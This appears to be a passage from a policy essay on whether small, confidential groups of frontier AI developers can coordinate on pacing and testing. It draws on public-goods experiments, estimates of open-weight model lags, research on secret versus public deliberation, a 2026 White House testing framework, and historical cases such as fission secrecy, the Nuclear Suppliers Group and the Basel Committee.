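Experiments on shared goods have produced different findings about group size. In the usual design, each participant receives tokens and decides how many to keep and how many to put into a group account. A token kept is worth 1 to its owner. A token in the group account pays a smaller amount, such as 0.3, to every member, including those who contributed nothing. Each participant therefore earns the most by keeping every token, even though the group as a whole earns the most if everyone contributes everything.

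In *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, Isaac and Walker (1988) varied group size and the return to each member separately. They found that the return mattered more than the number of people. Larger groups did worse when the individual return fell as the group grew, as it does when members crowd each other or have to divide a benefit.

Isaac et al. (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, extended the experiment to groups of 4 to 100 people. According to the summary in *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*, groups of 40 and 100 came closer to the best possible outcome than groups of 4 and 10 when the return was 0.3, but size made no significant difference when the return was 0.75.

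A contributor in a large group does far more good than one in a small group for the same sacrifice. If each token contributed returns 0.3 tokens to every member, it produces 1.2 tokens in total for a group of four and 30 for a group of 100. This might persuade people to contribute if they care about the others at all.

Larger groups can still cooperate less when the individual return is high. Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2013), in *Cooperation in Small Groups*, found that groups of eight cooperated more than groups of four when the return was low, but less when it was high. Pairs cooperated most at the high return.

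The effect of adding a developer should depend on the subject of the agreement. A warning about a new hacking technique is about as useful to each recipient when ten companies get it as when three do, so there is little reason to keep the group tiny unless secrecy requires it. A pacing agreement is more like the simulated markets, because a company that breaks it can take customers from all the companies that keep to it.

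### The smallest group that gains

In work published in the 1970s, the economist Thomas Schelling used the letter k for the smallest number of people who would benefit from a joint sacrifice even if everyone else refused to make it. If each token contributed returns 0.3 to every member, k is four, because three contributors get back only 0.9 each for every token they each give, while four get back 1.2. A group of four therefore needs everyone to contribute, but in a group of 40, four contributors come out ahead even if the other 36 refuse, which may be another reason the larger groups did better.

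In a hypothetical group of six developers, a delay costs the company that makes it $10 million and saves each of the six $3 million by making an accident less likely. If four of them delay, each of the four gains $12 million at a cost of $10 million, which leaves it $2 million better off. The other two each gain $12 million at no cost.

The four have a reason to stay together. If one leaves, the other three would each lose $1 million by continuing, so they stop, and the one that left gets nothing. A fifth developer doesn't have the same reason to join. Each of five members would gain $5 million, but the fifth would gain $12 million by leaving while the other four carried on. An agreement of exactly k members, here four, is therefore more stable than a larger one, even though the larger one would be better for the group.

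An outsider with a powerful and poorly protected model might cause the accident that the others delayed to prevent. The example leaves out this risk because it assumes that outsiders only enjoy the benefits. For AI, k therefore depends on which developers join as well as how many.

### Three developers wait and a fourth does not

If three leading developers stop improving their models for six months while an outsider four months behind them continues at its usual pace, the outsider catches up after four months. It is two months ahead when the others resume.

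A lag of four months is realistic. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, were on average four months behind the leading models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading model wasn't significantly better. The average gap was six months under a stricter rule, which requires the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, put the average gap at three months under the original rule.

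More recent estimates vary. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind on 3 December. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out in November, and a lag measured this way grows daily until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

The gap in hacking ability looks somewhat wider. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute found the leading open-weight model four to seven months behind, compared with the six to ten months it had measured for other open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of six to seven months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggests Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of tighter controls on chips and on copying from American models.

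| Estimate | Ability compared | Lag | Outsider's position after the six-month stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months | 2 months ahead |
| The same, stricter rule | General | 6 months | Level |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | About 3 months | About 3 months ahead |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | Between 2 months ahead and 1 behind |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Level or 1 month behind |
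| Tom's Hardware, projection | General | Up to 9 months | Up to 3 months behind |

These calculations assume that the outsider doesn't need the leaders' help, which is doubtful. One way to catch up is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. Tom's Hardware reports a widespread belief that Chinese companies have made much of their progress this way, though several of them deny it. With no new American models to copy, an outsider might slow down. At half its usual speed, the outsider in the example would finish a month behind instead of two months ahead.

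The leaders might also slow down without stopping. If they worked at half speed, an outsider four months behind would need eight months to catch up. Their lead may also be larger than estimated. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their best models.

Close American competitors may matter more as outsiders than open-weight developers do. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made the agreement, Meta would be outside it, and Tom's Hardware places Meta's models ahead of the best Chinese ones. Anthropic recently postponed early training by six weeks, which was too short for an open-weight developer three months behind to catch up, but a close American competitor could have used the time to overtake Anthropic. An agreement among three companies therefore needs either to include their nearest competitors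 or to keep any delay shorter than those competitors' lag.

### Starting small and adding members

Kenneth Oye, in *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), gave several reasons why cooperation among states gets harder as their number increases. Negotiation takes more information, it becomes more likely that at least one state will defect, and it is harder to punish the defector without hurting the others. The last problem is particularly serious for AI developers. If one developer breaks a pacing agreement, another can't retaliate by speeding up without also threatening every company that kept its word. Oye considered breaking negotiations into smaller groups, but warned that this can shift burdens onto those left out.

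In *Multilateralism with Small and Large Numbers* (1992), Miles Kahler argued that institutions can manage large numbers of participants, for instance by letting representatives negotiate for groups of countries. He also noted that the major powers had often made deals among themselves inside much larger organisations. Choosing a large body therefore doesn't rule out having a small group do most of the negotiating.

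In *Global Warming Gridlock* (2011), David Victor recommended starting climate policy with a club of the countries that matter most, letting them make offers that depend on what the others do, and bringing in more countries later. A few enthusiastic members can agree to something demanding, whereas an agreement that needs everyone's consent is limited to what its most reluctant member will accept.

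Victor's approach suits AI less well than climate change. Warming depends on total emissions, so a club of the largest emitters can do a lot of good even if smaller ones stay out. The danger from advanced AI may depend much more on the least careful developer with a powerful model. A club that covers 90% of frontier development could still fail because of the other 10%. Starting small makes more sense for test methods and warnings about threats, where each additional user adds to the benefit.

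The main objection to starting with a few developers and adding others later is that the early members write the rules for everyone who joins afterward, which worries Aidan Gomez of Cohere. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber argued in *Ruling the World* (2000) that a group that goes ahead without others can remove the option of carrying on as before, so that outsiders join even though they would have preferred no agreement. For example, if big customers bought only from developers that had passed the founders' tests, a smaller company might sign up to stay in business. Its membership would show that the founders had influence, but not that the rules were fair or made anyone safer.

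Founders can reduce this problem by giving new members an equal vote and setting a date to review all the rules. That makes joining more attractive, but the group then has to renegotiate the deal each time it grows. Disputes of this kind, over the terms of the deal, were one of the two most common causes of failure in the cartels Levenstein and Suslow studied.

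## What confidentiality does to bargaining, candour and accountability

Three chief executives can keep a conversation private far more easily than 40 committee delegates can. They might hide that they are talking, what each says, or what they agree to. These three kinds of secrecy have quite different effects, though people tend to call them all "confidential talks".

If the talks are secret, companies can explore an idea and drop it without explaining the failure to investors, and a company that worries about looking weak can make the first approach. Secrecy disadvantages people who would have asked for a seat, because they can't object to a meeting they haven't heard of.

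When the talks are public knowledge but the discussion is private, outsiders can ask who is taking part and judge the result once it is published. They can't find out who argued for what, or which options the group rejected. The privacy lets participants test half-formed ideas and admit weaknesses. Nuclear plant operators accept frank ratings from their peers partly because the ratings stay confidential, and AI developers' private channels for warnings also rely on confidentiality to encourage candour.

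Confidentiality damages accountability most when it covers the agreement itself. Customers, employees and regulators can't tell whether a company is keeping a promise if they don't know what it promised. The parties can still check on each other, but they may all prefer to overlook the same breach. Some details are worth hiding, such as the exact questions in a test for biological weapons knowledge, because someone could train a model to get around them if they were published. But that doesn't justify hiding which models have to be tested.

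### How closed doors help people concede

Suppose Alder and Birch are negotiating over a joint delay. Alder's negotiator can accept Birch's latest offer, which is worth 10 units to Alder, or hold out. Holding out has a 50% chance of winning a deal worth 12 and a 50% chance of ending the talks with nothing, so it is worth 6 on average. Alder's owners should want her to accept.

But if the owners watch her back down, they may think she is weak, which harms her career prospects by the equivalent of 5 units. Accepting is now worth 5 to her and holding out is worth 6, so she holds out. If the talks are private, the owners see the final deal but not who conceded, so she accepts.

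*Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, by the economists John Fingleton and Michael Raith, models negotiators who differ in how well they can read the other side. Their employers can't observe this skill directly. When employers watch the whole process, unskilled negotiators bargain more aggressively than they would behind closed doors, where employers see only the outcome. They do so to influence what their employers think of them.

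In *Open-door or closed-door?* (2004), the political scientist David Stasavage also considers loyalty. A representative may know more than the public about which policy would work, but the public can't be sure that the representative is on its side. In an open negotiation, a representative can prove loyalty by refusing to compromise, even when compromise would serve the public better. Closed negotiations remove this temptation, but they also make it harder to spot a disloyal representative.

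Privacy is therefore most useful when negotiators know a lot that the public doesn't and mostly share its interests. Frontier developers clearly meet the first condition, but the second is doubtful. Their executives answer to shareholders, and in a private meeting among companies there may be nobody to represent the people a model could harm.

Constitutional assemblies provide some historical evidence. Elster's *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (1995) draws many of its examples from the American convention of 1787, which met in secret in Philadelphia, and the French assembly of 1789–1791, which debated in public. Elster separates arguing, in which people try to persuade each other with reasons, from bargaining, in which they trade threats and offers. He returned to the comparison in *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies* (2000).

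In Elster's account, secrecy encourages bargaining because nobody has to present a selfish demand as good for everyone. People speaking in public have to offer impartial reasons, even insincere ones, and he calls this "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". But an audience makes speakers stubborn and tempts them to outbid each other. James Madison, a delegate to the Philadelphia convention, later recalled that if members had taken public positions early on, they would have felt obliged to defend them. Elster favours combining private committees with public debates in the full assembly.

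The delegates in Philadelphia kept their discussions secret but published the constitution they wrote, and state conventions then debated and voted on it. People who distrusted the process could still reject the result. But many people had no say in either the convention or the ratification, and the delegates' compromises over slavery bound them too.

### Who pays for private deals

Ferejohn, in *Secret Votes and Secret Talk*, accepts that experts sometimes need closed sessions to make effective policy, but warns that these sessions can harm the interests of people excluded from them. Trade disputes offer a way to measure this harm. When one country accuses another of breaking World Trade Organization rules, the two first hold private consultations, which make a settlement easier to reach. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* uses product-level trade data to show who gained from disputes that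 began in 1995 or later. After private settlements, the complaining country gained more than other exporters did. This advantage disappeared in cases that ended in a public ruling and was smaller when other countries joined the dispute as third parties.

Countries choose which disputes to settle, so the settled cases may have differed from the others from the start. Still, two large AI developers could make a similar deal without intending harm, such as by agreeing on a safety test that burdens smaller rivals most. An observer from a smaller company might notice the problem, but agreement could then take longer.

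*Negotiating with your mouth full* argues that when formal international meetings become public, negotiators have a reason to move sensitive discussions somewhere more private. The paper examines negotiations in the Council of the European Union from 1990 to 2019, including the use of informal breaks. If AI developers had to publish transcripts of their meetings, their executives could still call each other beforehand. A duty to publish the agreement is harder to avoid, because the staff who carry it out need to know what it requires.

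In *Why the Deliberative Ideal Justifies Publicity*, Pitseys accepts much of the case for secrecy, including that publicity can encourage crowd-pleasing speeches, conformity and bargaining. He examines Belgium's 2010–2011 state reform talks with these problems in mind, but still thinks the ideal of democratic deliberation justifies publicity. On this view, a private meeting isn't justified just because it produces better discussion.

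### The Federal Reserve learns of its transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, gave economists an unusual chance to compare private and public discussion. Staff had recorded its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed staff later erased the tapes. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, most members learned that staff had kept nearly complete transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts and later agreed to publish new ones with a five-year delay.

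Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they expected privacy with what they said once they expected publication. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publication could reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested whether members became less willing to disagree once they expected publication. They looked for dissent in the discussion because the formal votes were usually unanimous or close to it. Members voiced less disagreement with the chairman after the change than before it.

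Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, looked for both a benefit and a cost of transparency. Members who expect others to judge them may prepare more thoroughly, but they may also avoid standing out. The paper calls these effects discipline and conformity. The researchers followed 19 members over about four years on each side of the change. They counted words, statements, questions and numbers, and used software to group words into topics by how they occur together.

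They also expected publication to affect newcomers more than veterans, because newcomers have more reputation to build. They measured how the gap between a newcomer and a colleague with 20 more years in the Federal Reserve system changed after 1993. The table shows each change as a percentage of the average before publication.

| Measure | All members, economic discussion | All members, policy discussion | Newcomers relative to veterans, economic discussion | Newcomers relative to veterans, policy discussion |
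|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Up 10% (weak evidence) | Up 30% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Statements | No clear change | Down 16% | No clear change | Down 34% |
| Questions | No clear change | Down 29% | No clear change | Down 52% |
| Numbers mentioned | Up 53% | Up 45% | Up 48% | Up 78% |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | Not measured | No clear change | Not measured | Up 3.5% |

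Greenspan was partly right. In the policy discussion, members made longer statements and asked each other fewer questions. Newcomers withdrew the most and covered fewer topics. But in the economic discussion, where members presented prepared views, newcomers brought in more data and covered more topics.

To weigh the two effects, Hansen and colleagues checked whether the topics one member raised appeared later in other members' remarks. Newcomers became more influential by this measure. Their influence on what Greenspan discussed at the next meeting rose by 1.6% to 12.4% relative to veterans, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. The researchers conclude that discipline mattered at least as much as conformity.

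The two papers reach different conclusions partly because Meade and Stasavage studied only dissent, so they couldn't have found a benefit in preparation. They also compared the whole committee before and after 1993, so they could have attributed to publication the effects of other changes, such as an economy that gave members less to disagree about. Comparing newcomers with veterans in the same meeting controls for changes that affect everyone equally, but it would also miss the effect of publication if publication silenced all members equally.

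The evidence on dissent is fairly fragile. When Hansen and colleagues used Meade and Stasavage's original measure in their own comparison, newcomers dissented less, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. They found a significant difference only with a new measure that estimates the chance of dissent from the topics a member discussed. The drop in the number of statements may also be partly artificial, because staff began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993. Greater influence doesn't prove that interest rate decisions improved, and the researchers don't claim that they did.

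One recommendation is to publish the parts of a meeting where discipline matters most. The Bank of England does something close to this. Its rate-setters debate freely on the first day and read prepared explanations on the second, and in 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, after eight years. AI developers could also debate privately and then publish their reasons, but they would have to do it much sooner, because an explanation published eight years later is little use to someone a model has harmed.

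### The arithmetic of leaks

All of this assumes that a closed group can keep its secrets. If each of n participants leaks with independent probability p, the chance that nobody leaks is (1 − p)^n, and secrecy fails with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each member has a 5% chance of leaking, secrecy fails 14% of the time in a group of three and 87% of the time in a group of 40. For the larger group to be as safe as the smaller one, each member's chance of leaking would have to fall to about 0.4%.

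Here n counts the people who know, so if three companies each tell ten employees, n is 30 and the chance of a leak is 79%. A small group of developers keeps the advantage of its size only if each company also limits how many employees know.

People probably don't leak independently, because the same event can push many of them to do so. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a scandal, and each person leaks with probability 0.32 if it happens and 0.02 if it doesn't. Each person's average probability of leaking is still 0.05, but the chance of at least one leak falls to 12% for three people and 60% for 40. Leaks are concentrated in the cases with a scandal, so more of the other cases stay secret.

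Group size may also change p. A leaker is harder to identify among 40 people than among three, so members of the larger group may be more willing to leak. But the organiser of a large meeting may avoid revealing anything sensitive. The formula is still a useful warning about adding people, but the 87% isn't a forecast for any real committee.

### The unpublished White House testing framework

In August 2026, the White House met leading AI companies to review a framework for testing frontier models before release but kept the framework's text from the public. The government already had some access to unreleased models. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that those three companies agreed in May to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test theirs, while OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated existing agreements.

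On 2 June, President Trump ordered officials to create a broader framework within 60 days. Companies could choose to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order stated that this was not a mandatory licensing scheme. It also let officials classify the benchmarking process for identifying covered models and left the decision on each model to the director of the National Security Agency.

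An official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House wouldn't disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 4 August, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft discussed it at the White House. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) describes the document they reviewed as a draft, so it is unclear whether it was final.

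The meeting was public knowledge, but the discussion and the text were kept private, although some of the contents reached reporters within two days. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account, based partly on unnamed sources. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, which reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" was clearly defined.

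Developers would submit models nearly ready for launch, and officials from several parts of the administration would review them. The models would stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and even the developer's employees might have limited access. Limiting employees' access could be important because a company can use a powerful model internally long before it sells it.

SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) describes the terms differently. It reports that companies would provide access at least 30 days before release, and only for models with the most advanced hacking abilities. The leaks revealed enough to start an argument about the rules, but readers can't tell which account is right without the text.

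The White House gave no public reason for withholding the framework. Forlini suggests the reason may have been national security or a wish to avoid input from outside researchers. Security is a plausible reason to hide the test questions, and perhaps the exact thresholds, but a much weaker reason to hide the general definition of a covered model or the rules for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access.

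Smaller and open-source developers worry that a few dominant companies are shaping the rules. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present, though Forlini reports that several smaller ones attended. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which could spare their developers a review but could also hurt them if customers start to prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Companies that work with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model. The exclusion would also apply to the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most.

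Critics who want very different policies all object to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, said, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, fears a burdensome "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI so that people can see and question what it does. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling". Even Chris Lehane of OpenAI, which was at the meeting, had called for a clear national framework with "defined criteria" and timelines.

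On 10 September, the framework was still unpublished, and the White House had not indicated when it might be released, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, had written to the administration asking it to release the framework. Neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results of a review or say whether one had taken place.

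OpenAI's Sam Altman said that his company had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive". But outsiders don't know what standard the model had to meet or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. The administration could partly fix this without revealing any test questions. It could publish which models the framework covers, which companies take part, and whether each model completed its review before release.

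## What small closed groups of officials and scientists achieved

Older closed groups are easier to assess than the White House testing framework, because archives have opened and some participants have described what happened. Their members were mostly officials and scientists who weren't competing for customers, so in that respect they had an easier task than AI developers. They still had to worry about outsiders, leaks and whether everyone would keep their word.

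### Physicists try to withhold their results

In January 1939, physicists learned that a neutron can split a uranium atom. If each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split more atoms, and the resulting chain reaction might power a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried about such a chain reaction for years. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to share fission results privately instead of publishing them.

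Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs what happened from private papers and interviews. On 2 February, Szilard warned Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French team, that a cable proposing secrecy might follow. Two days later, Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, told Joliot that he was also working on fission, but didn't mention secrecy. After weeks without a cable, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and they published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

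The physicists in New York were still arguing. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to accept the majority's view, and asked *Physical Review* to hold Columbia's papers. The proposal finally went to Paris on 31 March. Scientists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two leading British physicists promised their support, a group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

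Joliot refused about a week later. He believed in open science, and his team doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees with only loose ties to Columbia. If others published first, the team might lose funding for its work on nuclear power. Papers passed around four countries would probably reach Germany anyway. The French had also seen an American news release that wrongly said a Washington laboratory had already published their main result. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 history of the bomb project, instead attributes the refusal to a letter that appeared in *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement.

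Joliot was in something like an assurance game, where withholding results made sense only if the others did the same, and Fermi's letter had given him little reason to expect that they would. Szilard thought Columbia should withhold its results even if the French published. Columbia could then read Joliot's work without sharing its own, which might persuade him to stop publishing. The Columbia group gave up and published, so nobody found out whether this would have worked.

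On 22 April, the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. Withholding the estimate might only have delayed these warnings. According to *Nuclear Fission* (1986), it was common knowledge in 1939 that a hugely destructive bomb had come closer.

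### The journal committee of 1940

By the following spring, Szilard was persuading people one at a time. He withheld his own paper on nuclear reactors and convinced a graduate student to hold back a thesis. George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, asked Fermi to keep secret a measurement showing that carbon absorbs so few neutrons that it was suitable for a reactor. German scientists later got this measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to a rare form of hydrogen they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the correct value could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

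This approach depended on knowing which researchers had results that should be kept secret. In June 1940, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium because they hadn't noticed that their work was relevant to bombs.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, organised a more systematic review of papers through the National Research Council, part of the US National Academy of Sciences. When journal editors had doubts about a paper, they sent it to Breit, who usually circulated it to a six-member subcommittee and then told the editors whether to print it. Authors whose papers he withheld could expect them to be published later with the original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. According to Weart, Breit wrote to editors around the start of June and controlled all American fission publications within weeks. Smyth dates Breit's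 proposal to April, so gaining that control may have taken a couple of months. The arrangement was voluntary, and Smyth congratulates the country's scientists on their "complete cooperation".

Breit had large advantages over Szilard. German troops were overrunning France, and one physicist told Breit he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. The war had already stopped British and French physicists from publishing, so Breit needed no foreign agreement. He also needed only a few editors to cooperate, whereas Szilard had needed every laboratory. AI developers have no equivalent of those editors, since each company can release a model by itself.

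In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that fission papers had disappeared from American journals, took this as a sign of a secret bomb project, and wrote to Stalin.

### A banking plan from a duck hunt

In November 1910, six men travelled to a private club on Jekyll Island, off the coast of Georgia, to design a central bank. They were Senator Nelson Aldrich, his secretary Arthur Shelton, the Treasury official A. Piatt Andrew, and the bankers Henry Davison, Frank Vanderlip and Paul Warburg. Congress was about to meet, and the United States had suffered a national banking panic about every fifteen years, most recently in 1907.

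Richardson and Romero's *The Meeting at Jekyll Island* explains that Aldrich feared a plan from Wall Street would fail in Congress. The men therefore pretended to be going duck hunting, boarded his private railway car one at a time, and used only first names in front of the staff. In about ten days they agreed on a Reserve Association of America, with fifteen branches that would hold banks' reserves and issue currency. Member banks would elect the branches' directors, with more votes for larger banks. Aldrich presented the plan to his own National Monetary Commission in January 1911 without telling its members where it had come from.

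The Jekyll Island plan failed even though its authorship was secret, because critics could still see that its voting rules could give the largest banks too much influence. The Democrats campaigned against it in 1912 and won the presidency and both houses of Congress. But they wanted reform too, and they consulted Warburg on their own bills. The Federal Reserve Act, which Congress passed in December 1913, closely resembled the plan in its technical details but was very different in who would make decisions. Allan Meltzer, a historian of the Federal Reserve, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the group had wanted a private system like the Bank of England.

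The six men who met at Jekyll Island clearly influenced the Federal Reserve Act, but the effect of the meeting itself is less clear. Warburg had been publishing criticisms of American banking since 1907, and he would probably have advised the Democrats even if he had never gone. The secrecy may have helped the men work out the details, but almost all of their work that lasted first went through a public fight in Congress.

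The men's only promise to each other was to keep quiet, which they did for about twenty years. The journalist B. C. Forbes described the trip in 1916, but few people noticed, and those who did thought it was "a mere yarn".

### Nuclear suppliers meet in London

India tested a nuclear explosive in May 1974, using plutonium made in a Canadian-supplied reactor with heavy water from the United States. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) already required exporters to sell nuclear equipment only under safeguards, meaning inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). But the treaty didn't specifically cover technical know-how, and France, a major exporter, had refused to sign it.

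US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger chose a "low visibility" meeting of the most advanced nuclear suppliers (Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany) over a large, well-publicised conference. National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes months of secret talks to bring in France, without which West Germany and Japan were unlikely to join. French officials worried about appearing to join a "cartel" against countries without nuclear technology. They asked for decisions by consensus, confidential meetings and no effect on contracts that France had already signed. Kissinger accepted all three conditions shortly before the first meeting, in April 1975.

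The suppliers agreed on guidelines that November, thirteen months after the first American approach to Moscow. They would export items on a "trigger list" only under IAEA safeguards and only if the buyer promised not to make nuclear explosives. They would also show restraint in selling technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. The motives were partly commercial. Nonproarchive's *Pages 13-18 from FCO 66754* (2023), which summarises a confidential British record of the June meeting, describes the aim as common rules that would avoid unfair competition. The delegates also discussed how to handle leaks and what to say publicly about the meeting.

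The need for consensus weakened the guidelines. Canada wanted "full-scope" safeguards, which would open all of a buyer's nuclear facilities to inspection, not only those using the imported goods. France refused, and Kissinger wouldn't risk losing France over it. The trigger list also left out dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. By 1978–79, British officials had discovered that Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network was trying to buy dual-use equipment to run uranium-enrichment centrifuges.

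The guidelines stayed secret for more than two years. After a meeting in November 1976, a British member of parliament urged the government to lift the secrecy and seek public support, according to Hansard's *Nuclear Material Suppliers London Meeting*. In September 1977, the suppliers decided to publish the guidelines, mainly to calm fears among countries outside the group that it was a "secret cartel". The IAEA released the text the following February.

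By then the group had grown to fifteen members, but they still disagreed over full-scope safeguards, and they stopped meeting in 1978. The published guidelines continued to spread, and by January 1985 seven more countries, including Australia and Bulgaria, had written to the IAEA about them, according to a list in the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

The group resumed its meetings in 1991, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. In 1992 it adopted full-scope safeguards, which Canada had argued for in 1975, and controls on dual-use goods. According to its members' account in IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the group has 48 member governments and no secretariat, still decides by consensus, and issues guidelines that aren't legally binding. Members publish their decisions but keep their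 meetings confidential, which they say allows frank discussion and makes consensus easier.

### An exception for India

In 2008, the United States proposed letting members sell nuclear goods to India, which had nuclear weapons, had never signed the NPT and did not accept full-scope safeguards. India had offered to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, accept inspections of the civilian ones, tighten its export controls and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. The group approved the exception by consensus in September. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, accused the United States of putting "strong-arm pressure" on six governments that had openly opposed the exception.

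The exception is defensible, since India accepted more inspection than before and sales to it would go only to safeguarded civilian facilities. But the group was created because of India's 1974 test, and it had now exempted India from its most important rule. Consensus formally gives every member a veto, but some governments may find it very hard to use theirs against a powerful ally. The exception didn't make India a member. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that the group has repeatedly rejected India's applications because India remains outside the NPT.

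Each government in the Nuclear Suppliers Group licenses its own exports, so compliance depends on how it reads the group's guidelines. In 2001, Russia shipped reactor fuel to India although most other members thought this broke the guidelines. China, which joined in 2004, later sold more reactors to Pakistan and argued that an earlier agreement covered them.

### Bank supervisors write a world standard

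Several banks failed in 1974, including Herstatt in West Germany. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, responded by setting up a committee of banking supervisors in Basel, Switzerland. Drach (2018), in *Basel banking supervisors and the construction of an international standard-setter institution*, describes its members as senior officials from twelve countries who mostly ranked below their governors. At least 127 people attended between 1975 and 1987. The governors gave them a lot of freedom, partly because few other people understood the subject. The committee met in private and at first served mainly as a place to exchange ideas.

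In the 1980s, the members turned to bank capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. After the Latin American debt crisis, they feared that banks had too little of it, but a country that demanded more on its own would put its banks at a disadvantage. Serious work on a common rule began in 1984. In January 1987, the United States and Britain announced a joint standard. The political scientist Ethan Kapstein argues in *Governing the Global Economy* (1994) that this pushed the other countries to settle. It is a good example of starting small, though the other members had to respond to terms the first two had already chosen.

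The committee published a draft in December 1987, took comments and released the final accord in July 1988. Banks had until the end of 1992 to satisfy

capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%.

Suppose a bank has lent $100 million to companies and $100 million to home buyers, and holds $100 million of its own government's bonds. Under the accord, the company loans count in full, the mortgages at half their value and the bonds at zero, so the bank's risk-weighted assets are $150 million and it needs $12 million of capital.

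According to the Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee*, the committee stated in 1993 that international banks in the Group of Ten met the accord's minimum requirements, and the accord eventually spread to "virtually all countries with active international banks". But this is the committee's own account, and a country can adopt a rule without enforcing it. In *Governing Finance* (2008), the political scientist Andrew Walter found "mock compliance" in several East Asian countries after the financial crisis of 1997–98. Their governments had formally adopted international standards, but supervisors were lenient with banks that would have struggled to meet them.

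The 8% rule also had a large loophole. It required the same capital for a loan to the safest company as for a loan to the riskiest, so a bank could lend to riskier borrowers at higher interest without needing more capital. The committee's second accord, published in 2004, was meant to measure risk more precisely and relied more on banks' own models. Banks still entered the crisis of 2007–09 with too much debt and too little ready cash. Many people stopped trusting the capital ratios that banks reported, and the committee found worrying differences in how banks calculated risk. The committee did not begin a full programme of checking how its members put the rules into law until 2012. In 2017 it limited how far a bank's own models could reduce the capital it needed.

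### Biologists call a halt in public

By 1973, biologists could join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger, and the Academy turned to Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University. Berg met with a small group of colleagues in April 1974, and in July eleven scientists published a letter in *Science* and other journals.

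The signatories asked researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would insert DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health to write guidelines and called for an international meeting.

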